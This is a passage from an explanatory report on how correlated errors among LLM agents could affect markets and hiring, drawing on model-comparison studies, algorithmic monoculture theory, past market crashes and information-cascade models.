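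The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers like those that people or other models have rated highly. They compared versions of the open Tulu 3 models from before and after this step. The correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so preference training improved each agent while reducing the benefit of adding more agents.

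### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and higher still between more accurate models.

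Random choice is a weak baseline, because both people and models choose some wrong answers more often than others. These percentages also can't be used in the formula for the effective number, because the formula requires a correlation between errors.

Such correlations can be calculated from forecasts of real events, but they are easy to misread. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was counted as 0 or 1, so the outcome was a large shared part of any two forecasters' errors. If two people ignored the questions and each picked a random number between 40% and 60% for every one, and half the questions resolved as yes, their errors would have a correlation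 of about 0.99 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The 0.77 therefore doesn't measure how much the models' reasoning overlaps.

Numerical estimates mostly avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions requiring rough numerical estimates. The errors in different models' answers had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families did tasks such as classifying the relation between two sentences, and were equivalent to about two independent judges.

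Few of these tests used the strongest models now available. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The newest models make fewer mistakes, but if that pattern holds, those mistakes could be even more alike.

### Trading decisions

Ross, So and colleagues measured correlation in trades in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026). They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between price and value. The remainder was correlated across models, so averaging more models could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model. By the formula, any number of such models would count as at most about two independent ones.

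The correlation was higher between more capable models (as measured by general benchmarks), and sharing a provider made no significant difference. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for a link with capability is weaker than the reported statistics suggest.

Acting alike did not in itself harm the market when Ross and colleagues simulated trading with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each in separate runs. The agents saw a good estimate of the asset's value, and the price stayed closer to that value as more of them replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

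The researchers then gave every agent market commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market of only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so some of the error may come from following instructions rather than from shared misjudgment. The effect on the price is the same either way, because all the agents err together.

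### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. People who worry about shared models often assume instead that sharing improves decisions in normal times but occasionally leads to disaster, by analogy with a field planted with one crop, which thrives until a disease arrives.

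In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives every firm that uses it the same ranking.

Suppose two firms are hiring from the same three candidates, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever the shared ranking puts that person first or second, which is 80% of the time.

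If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the good candidate 50% of the time. When it fails, the second firm chooses from an independent ranking, with one of the weak candidates already gone. It succeeds if its recruiter ranked the good candidate first (50%), or second behind the person the first firm hired (12.5%). The chance that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%. The less accurate recruiters do slightly better because the second firm's independent ranking gives it another chance to identify the good candidate.

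Yet each firm still prefers the algorithm whatever the other does.

| A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| It uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and end up at 40.0% instead of the 40.6% they could have had. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, as long as the errors in the rankings meet two general conditions.

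The loss in the example is small and would disappear if the algorithm were a little better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Individual applicants can still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

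Making the same choice does more harm in financial trading than in hiring. In the hiring model, the second firm can still hire someone else when its first choice has gone, whereas traders who all send the same order must trade at the worse price their combined orders create. The argument about incentives still applies, because each trader gains by switching to the most accurate model and bears only a small part of the harm from the market having one less independent opinion.

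### Why identical agents sometimes disagree

Copies of one model do not always act alike, as the split among Anand and colleagues' LLM investors showed. The test with numerical estimates helps explain how this fits with the high correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compared each answer with the same model's average answer to that question and found that the deviations were almost perfectly independent. A model's answers scatter at random around a center that may itself be wrong, so averaging many copies removes the scatter but not the error in the center.

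How much two copies agree therefore depends on the question. If the model has a strong tendency toward one answer, nearly every copy will give it, as when almost all the server agents chose server A. The model had no such tendency in the middle range of the fund game, so its copies split. Such splits can reduce crowding, but they add no information to a price and make it harder for investors to coordinate on staying in a fund.

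### Does mixing models help?

Ross and colleagues divide the part of an agent's behavior that isn't a response to mispricing into three components. One comes from the model family, one from the environment that all the agents share, and one is specific to the agent. Agents from the same family share the family and environment components, while agents from different families share only the environment component. Mixing families can therefore lower the correlation between agents, but not below the share of the variance that comes from the environment.

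Measurements by Begin and colleagues on four small models from different developers fit this pattern. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model counted as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 would count as 2.2. No number of different models with that correlation would count as more than 2.5.

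Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. This lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Adding a second model family would lower the correlation only slightly more and is much harder to arrange. Making the answers more random had a similar effect on the correlation but made the agents less accurate.

The benefit of mixing models depends on which ones are mixed. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five forecasting systems on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

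Removing Grok from the options lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, even though Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The gains are modest and reported without confidence intervals, but they suggest that a firm should choose a second model whose errors differ from the first's, and that picking one from a different company doesn't reliably ensure this.

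Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated automated investment advice to examine how model diversity might affect a whole market. One provider currently accounts for about 80% of chatbot use. At that concentration, clients' combined views are worth those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are, and perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5. These figures don't independently confirm the earlier ones, because Kohli took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues.

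Diversity did limit the damage from a fault in one model. When the dominant provider's model became too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same fault affected one of ten equal providers. But when all the providers received the same bad news, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten were equal.

Using different models also did nothing to reduce rare market-wide sell-offs in Kohli's simulation. Differences in the models' views mostly moved money between stocks. The sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut clients' holdings when volatility rose or losses mounted, and these rules worked the same way whichever model gave the advice. Varying the rules, spreading out the trades and limiting how much agents could trade at once reduced the sell-offs by 63%. The simulation contains no language models, so the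 result depends on Kohli's assumption that such rules will be common and similar.

Experiments with language models that manage portfolios could test some of these assumptions. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, will place LLM agents in a simulated market and compare their investments with those of managers that follow fixed rules. BIS plans to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies that tendency and which interventions change it. It listed the project as ongoing on June 4, and no results had appeared by early December.

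## Evidence from market crashes: August 2007, May 2010 and later

The best-documented crashes involving automated traders happened before LLM agents existed. Most of the programs followed fixed rules or statistical models, and people often decided when to switch them off. These crashes are still useful evidence because each program had to act without knowing what the others held or were about to do, and because investigators later reconstructed the events, in one case second by second.

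### August 2007: funds that held the same stocks

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable American hedge funds lost a great deal of money in three days. These were quantitative funds, which use statistical models to rank hundreds or thousands of stocks. They buy the stocks ranked highly and short the ones ranked poorly, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides are equal in size, a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect the funds. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses between 5% and 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which suggests that its risk model had left something out.

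Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy similar to the funds' own. Every day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, in proportion to their difference from the average. If the average stock fell 1%, the strategy puts twice as much money into a stock that fell 3% as into one that fell 2%. It makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse and loses money when they continue. They tend to continue when somebody is selling off a large portfolio over several days, so heavy losses in the simulation are a sign of forced selling.

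| August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Simulated strategy | Strategy with borrowed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The last column assumes that for each dollar of its own, a fund held $4 of stocks and was short another $4. Khandani and Lo chose this ratio of 8 to 1 because the strategy had become much less profitable as more money went into it. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. By then a fund needed a ratio of about 8 to 1 to earn what it had earned at 2 to 1 in 1998.

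A fund that followed the strategy with borrowed money all week would have lost an unremarkable 1.7%, but one that closed its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 25%.

Khandani and Lo think the trouble started outside the stock market, when a large fund or a bank's trading desk, probably one with losses on subprime mortgages, needed cash and quickly closed a portfolio of stocks because they were easy to sell. Its sales pushed down the prices of the stocks it owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of those it had shorted. Any other fund with similar positions lost money on both sides and had to reduce its own.

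Borrowing made these reductions large. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and $800 million of positions. Losses like those of Tuesday and Wednesday leave it with $84 million. To get back to a ratio of 8 to 1, it has to close $128 million of positions, leaving $672 million. Every dollar lost leads to eight dollars of further trades, in the same direction as the trades that caused the loss. Each fund that closed positions therefore gave the others more reason to close theirs, which made leaving the trade a strategic complement, as in a run.

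Each fund knew its own positions, its own losses and the price of every stock. It did not know how many rivals held the same portfolio or how much they had borrowed, and Khandani and Lo list this ignorance of how crowded the trade was among the likely causes. A fund also couldn't tell why prices were moving. It was right to hold on if a rival was selling to raise cash, but to get out if the model had stopped working, and on Wednesday evening the prices fit both explanations. The simulated strategy would have taken larger positions after its losses, because the price gaps it bets on had grown, but lenders and risk limits required smaller ones.

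The funds could end up with the same stocks without copying each other, because many of them searched the same historical data for patterns and found the same ones. Many also managed risk with the same few commercial software packages. This is the closest precedent for agents that share a language model, although the funds shared data and risk software rather than trading models.

Several details support the forced-selling explanation. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were probably not selling stocks in general. Prices bounced back on Friday, as expected if the earlier moves came from a need for cash and not from news about the companies. The losses were concentrated in the stocks that such funds trade most. Over the three bad days, the strategy lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies by market value and 3.46% in the largest tenth, but it made money in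 the smallest tenth, whose shares are hard to trade in bulk.

Still, Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records, and they called their conclusions tentative. Their follow-up paper (Khandani and Lo, 2010) used transactions data to revise the timeline. It dates one wave of forced selling to the morning of August 1 and another to August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m., a day before the heavy losses appear in the table. It also suggests that traders who normally take the other side of such sales withdrew their money starting on August 8, when the funds most needed someone to trade with.

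In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was soon close to collapse, but the simulated stock strategy was barely affected. By 2007, more firms were trading both bonds and stocks, much more money was following similar stock strategies, and funds were borrowing more. Khandani and Lo suspect that all three changes helped mortgage losses spread to stocks.

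### May 6, 2010: a rule that followed volume

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to hedge stocks it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. These details come from the official report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

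Over the next 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

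Tying sales to volume is reasonable in a normal market, where heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. On May 6, however, much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, had bought some of the contracts and were reselling them, mostly to each other. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. That was about 49% of all trading in those seconds, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

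The selling program counted this trading as volume and, as CNNMoney (2010) summarized the report, reacted to rising volume by sending more sell orders. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the feedback can be. Suppose other traders exchange V contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times in all. If the program sells s contracts a minute, it settles where:

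s = 0.09 × (V + m × s), which gives s = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

With V at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each contract it sells changes hands once, about 1,960 if each changes hands six times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Beyond about eleven times, sales grow every minute without levelling off.

The real figures show the same pattern. On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of 2.4 million contracts during the main session, or about 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the 9% rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. On May 6, the program sold an average of about 2,600 a minute before the pause. If the pace of the hot-potato seconds had lasted a whole minute, the rule would have required selling about 20,000 contracts in the next minute. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*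 (2010) reports that the same company had once taken over five hours to sell the same number of contracts it sold in about 20 minutes on May 6.

These comparisons don't show how much of the extra volume came from hot potato trading, because a sudden fall in price also brings in many other traders. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, says only that this trading sped up the program's sales and so probably increased their impact on the price.

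All traders in this market could see waiting orders at up to ten price levels on either side of the last trade, and the price and size of each completed trade, but the exchange did not reveal who was behind them. A high-frequency trader that bought from the program therefore couldn't tell that one seller accounted for so many of the orders, or that it had tens of thousands of contracts left. It also couldn't tell whether the next buyer was a pension fund that would keep the contract or another fast program about to resell it. The selling program was set to trade without regard to price, although it had prices available.

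Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every trade and the accounts on both sides, which the traders themselves did not have. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior and found 16 high-frequency traders, which made up about 29% of the day's volume. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. But in the minutes before the low, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Other traders bought most of that excess, and many of them were probably selling stocks at the same time to balance their purchases.

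The high-frequency traders did not behave unusually as the price fell. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft that a reader could not pick out May 6 from charts of these traders' holdings over four days if the prices and dates were removed. The traders bought a little at first, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

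The record therefore fits the explanation that one sale was far larger than the fast traders were together willing to hold, since each sensibly kept its holdings small. Private signals about what American companies were worth seem to have played little part, because the price returned almost to its earlier level within 40 minutes. The traders lacked information about the orders themselves, namely how much more selling was coming and who would be left to buy.

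Outsiders can't easily check the analysis, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC later ended academic access to them. According to the 2014 draft, other researchers may never validate its results. But *HFTs and Flash Events*, a later paper on similar episodes, reports that a 2017 study led by Aldrich confirmed the findings. It also identifies the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed.

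### Did the markets come apart first?

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. The E-mini and a fund called SPY both track the S&P 500, so their prices should move together. If a large sale makes the E-mini cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which brings the prices back into line. Menkveld (2017) explains that this arbitrage connects the seller to buyers in other markets. When the arbitrage stops, the seller has only the buyers in its own market, and the same sale moves the price much further.

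Menkveld and Yueshen (2018), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke before the crash. According to Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, prices for the same securities drifted apart across trading venues shortly before the fall, and the stocks where this happened first also crashed first. At the widest point, the E-mini was on sale for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a very large gap for two nearly identical products. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling in the cut-off market cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

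The timing of the sales also counts against blaming the seller alone. If the program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and finished in about 20 minutes, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes while the price was recovering, more than twice its rate during the fall. Heavy selling was evidently not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

Nobody has shown why the arbitrage stopped. Traders may have pulled back because prices were already moving too fast, in which case the gap between the markets was partly a symptom of the crash. The two accounts are compatible, since a sale that a connected market could have handled may overwhelm an isolated one. The selling program couldn't have detected whether its market was still connected, because its rule used only the volume in that market.

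Some of the orders on traders' screens may also have been fake. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the American authorities' case that he placed large sell orders he never meant to fill, including on May 6, to make others expect a fall. Sarao later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to placing fake orders. It remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash, but they illustrate how agents that learn from each other's visible orders can be misled, since an order costs little to place and cancel.

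### October 15, 2014: record volume and few firm offers

US Treasury bonds had a similar episode in the other direction on October 15, 2014, when prices jumped and then fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. According to a joint staff report published in July 2015 by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, such a large swing and reversal in so short a time, with no obvious cause, was unprecedented in the market's recent history. The only major news, on retail sales, had come out an hour earlier.

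According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the staff found that trading surged after the retail figures while market depth, the amount on offer at prices close to the latest one, declined. The staff also found that banks and high-speed trading firms had changed how they traded because prices were so volatile, and that some investors were closing out bets on higher interest rates, which meant buying bonds. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) reports that banks cut back their market making during six minutes of the episode and for a time made few or no offers to buy.

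A dealer can see the offers on the screen but not which competitors are about to withdraw theirs. When one withdraws, the remaining dealers have to take more of the next large order, so quoting becomes riskier for them. Quoting is therefore a strategic complement, like staying in a fund: each dealer has more reason to do it when others do. But dealers also had a reason to withdraw regardless of what the others did, because volatile prices make any position riskier. The joint report lists several possible causes without singling one out. Trading never stopped and total volume reached a record, but as in 2010, high volume did not mean that a large order would find willing buyers and sellers.

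Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015) reported that the staff also found an unusual amount of self-trading, in which one firm is on both sides of a trade. Jaswal (2015), in *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'*, gives its share as 14.9% in ten-year Treasury notes and 11.5% in the matching futures, mostly between trading firms' own automated systems. A firm may self-trade deliberately to make a market look busy, or by accident when it runs several programs that each follow their own signals without checking the others. Jaswal doubts that self-trading was the main cause of the volatility but notes that it can lead to artificial prices. Accidental self-trading would be a coordination failure inside a single firm, whose programs could share their positions if the firm designed them to.

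### Fast traders usually steady single stocks

These episodes give a one-sided picture of automated trading, because people study the days when something went wrong. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined extreme moves more systematically. It found that when a single stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average traded against the move, buying when others rushed to sell and selling when others rushed to buy. It found little evidence that these traders caused extreme moves.

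When several stocks moved sharply at the same time, high-frequency traders instead took more liquidity than they supplied, meaning they mostly traded against other people's standing offers rather than making their own.

Risk limits are one likely reason, though this is an inference that Brogaard and colleagues did not test. Suppose a trader holds $1 million in each of 100 stocks, and each stock typically moves by 2% a day. The portfolio typically gains or loses about $200,000 if the stocks move independently, because most of the gains and losses cancel, but $2 million if they all move together. A trader that can comfortably take on one falling stock may therefore have to cut its holdings when a hundred fall at once. Its competitors have similar limits and will reach them at about the same time.

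A test on one stock, or on one agent in an otherwise normal market, can make a group of automated traders look more dependable than it is, because how readily they take the other side of a trade depends on how many others need a counterparty at the same moment.

### What carries over to LLM agents

An LLM agent faces the same limits on information as an older program. On an anonymous exchange, it sees the same prices and order sizes as everyone else, but not who is selling, how much more they have to sell or how many other agents hold the same position. Better reasoning can help it guess, but experienced people with the same kind of data could not be sure either on the Wednesday evening of the August 2007 crash.

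The risk from borrowing also applies to AI agents. A lender can demand its money back regardless of whether a person, a formula or a language model picked the stocks, and the automatic risk rules in Kohli's simulation didn't depend on who picked them either.

The fixed rule of May 2010 is a weaker parallel, because an LLM agent with the same order might notice that the price had fallen 5% without any news, and stop. It might also conclude that others knew something it didn't and sell faster, or it might follow an instruction to sell 9% of volume. Agents that share a model could all make the same choice. They may also fail to get out of a bad situation, as the GPT-5.4 mini drivers did when they stayed in a traffic jam beside an almost empty road.

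LLM agents are also slower than high-frequency traders. In May 2010, those traders passed 27,000 contracts back and forth in about 14 seconds, and a language model that reasons before acting might make a few decisions in that time. LLM agents are more likely to choose positions or supervise faster programs than to replace those programs. August 2007 is therefore the better guide to their risks, since it played out over days and the damage came from the positions firms held.

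Agents that read the news can all be misled by the same false report, a danger that the funds of 2007 mostly avoided. Yueshen mentions a flash crash in 2013 that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. An LLM agent might check such a report against other sources before trading, but in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, misleading commentary that reached every agent was enough to distort prices.

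The agents that retail customers now use may be less exposed to forced selling. A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in its own account. If that rules out borrowing, the customer would lose money when prices fell, but the agent would not have to sell. Thousands of such agents could still crowd into the same stock, but unlike the funds that had to cut their positions in August 2007, they could wait for the price to recover.

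## Acting in turn: learning from earlier moves and copying them

In the drug forecast, the price was far too low because all hundred agents submitted their figures at once. Now suppose they submit in turn, and each sees every earlier figure. An agent with a positive signal goes first and submits 39%. The second agent can tell from the 39% that the first signal was positive. It multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and submits 49% if its own signal is also positive, or submits 30% if its signal is negative. After sixty positive signals and forty negative ones, in any order, the last agent submits more than 99.9%.

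Taking turns works this well only because each agent's precise probability reveals its signal. Suppose instead that each agent votes for the outcome it thinks more likely. The first agent votes for rejection even after a positive signal, because 39% is less than half. It would have voted the same way after a negative signal, so the second agent learns nothing from the vote and votes for rejection too, as do the other ninety-eight. The result is an information cascade in which none of the hundred signals affects the votes.

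### How a cascade starts

A cascade can also start when neither outcome is initially more likely. Two independent papers showed this in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The second, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, considers a new product or practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Agents decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has an equally accurate private signal and sees earlier agents' choices but not their signals. An indifferent agent tosses a coin.

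Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time.

1. The first agent follows its signal.
2. The second agent infers the first one's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents chose differently, their signals must have conflicted, so the third agent is in the same position as the first. If both adopted, the third adopts too, whatever its own signal.

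The last step follows from Bayes' rule. If the product is good, both agents adopt it with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. If it is bad, both adopt it with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. Two adoptions therefore give odds of about 1.71 to 1 that the product is good. A negative signal divides these odds by 1.5, which leaves 1.14 to 1, or 53%, so the third agent still adopts. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from that choice and adopts as well, as does every agent after it.

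When the product is good, the first two agents both adopt it 48% of the time and both reject it 28% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two agents. The share of sequences that settle on the wrong choice is therefore:

0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28) ≈ 36.8%

This happens quickly. The chance that ten agents have acted without starting a cascade is 0.24⁵, or less than 0.1%.

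An agent that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so seeing a long line of earlier choices reduces its chance of error by only about three percentage points. An agent that saw 101 independent signals and sided with the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time.

| Accuracy of each signal | One signal is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of 101 signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
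| 55% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | less than 0.01% |

Copying is the best choice for each agent in a cascade. An agent that followed its own signal instead would give useful information to every later agent but gain nothing itself.

### A large consensus can rest on little evidence

A thousand adoptions in a row provide no more evidence than the two that started the cascade. Those two give odds of 1.71 to 1 that the product is good, which is stronger evidence than one positive signal (1.5) but weaker than two (2.25). The consensus is therefore easy to break. Suppose a negative public report appears that is as accurate as one agent's signal. The odds fall to 1.14 to 1, so an agent whose own signal is also negative now rejects the product. Choices again depend on private signals, so later agents can learn from those choices.

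Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public reports would help a line of 1,000 agents whose signals are right 75% of the time. Without reports, the line ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. With one report on average, this rises to 86%, and with ten, to 98%. But a vague report that appears before anyone has acted can leave some agents worse off, because it may lead the first agents to ignore their own signals.

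Letting the best-informed agent act first can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first agent is right 61% of the time and all the others 60%. The second agent then copies the first regardless of its own signal, as does everyone after it, so the group is right 61% of the time. If the first agent is right only 59% of the time, the second follows its own signal when the two conflict. Its choice then reveals its signal to later agents, and the group ends up right 66% of the time. A firm that runs several models might therefore get better decisions by having its strongest model act last, when it can overrule a weak consensus.

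The cascades in this model also depend on agents having only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by In Ho Lee that behavior generally converges on the right answer when agents can choose from a continuous range. The agents that submitted probabilities in turn avoided a cascade for the same reason. Cascades still occur in Banerjee's model, where choices are continuous, because only the exactly right choice is rewarded.

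### Why a moving price weakens cascades

Adopting the product costs the same however many others have adopted it. In a financial market, buying usually becomes more expensive as others buy, which removes much of the reason to copy them.

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and traders have signals that are right 70% of the time. A market maker, which buys from and sells to all the traders, always sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far, so the price starts at 50. If the first trader has a good signal, it values the asset at 70 and buys. The market maker infers the signal and raises the price to 70. If the next trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, so it values the asset at 50 and sells at 70, even though the previous trader bought. If it has a good signal, it values the asset at about 84 and buys.

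The price reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, so a trader's estimate differs from it only because of the trader's own signal. Acting on that signal is always the most profitable choice, so each trade still adds information.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that this protection depends on what traders are uncertain about. Herding here means following the trend in past trades regardless of one's own signal. Price changes prevent it if traders are uncertain only about whether some event has raised or lowered the asset's value. Herding can occur if the market is also uncertain whether an event has happened.

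Suppose the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of an event and that most trades are therefore random. It raises the price to just 58 after two purchases. A trader that has received a signal knows there was an event, and that the two buyers very probably had signals too. Even if its own signal is bad, it values the asset at about 69, so it buys. This herding does not necessarily distort the price, because the market maker gives little weight to trades that could be copies. The risk of mispricing is greater when the market maker is also unsure how good the traders' information is.

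### LLM agents in place of professional traders

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino (2009) tested this theory on 32 financial professionals in London. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with LLM agents in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results.

Each group had eight traders. In every round, each trader said what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and the computer then chose one trader to act. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, and partly rational if the trader would follow one signal and not trade on the other.

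| | Professionals | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Event certain** | | |
| Rational | 46% | 61% |
| Partly rational | 20% | 29% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Event uncertain** | | |
| Rational | 51% | 97% |
| Partly rational | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. When the event was certain, Llama 3 made rational decisions 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so only 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals. Those two models often chose not to trade on one of the signals.

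Calling the 97% "rational" is also generous. When the event was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the LLM agents' decisions, but they never herded. Their written reasoning suggests that most of them ignored the earlier trades. They valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody else had traded.

In one round, for example, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it would sell on a bad signal because the asset was worth 30, but given the earlier trades it was worth 83. The same error led agents to trade against the market when the event was certain. After a run of sales had lowered the price to about 16, two agents said they would buy even on a bad signal because the asset was worth 30. So these models avoided cascades mainly because they learned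 too little from others' trades.

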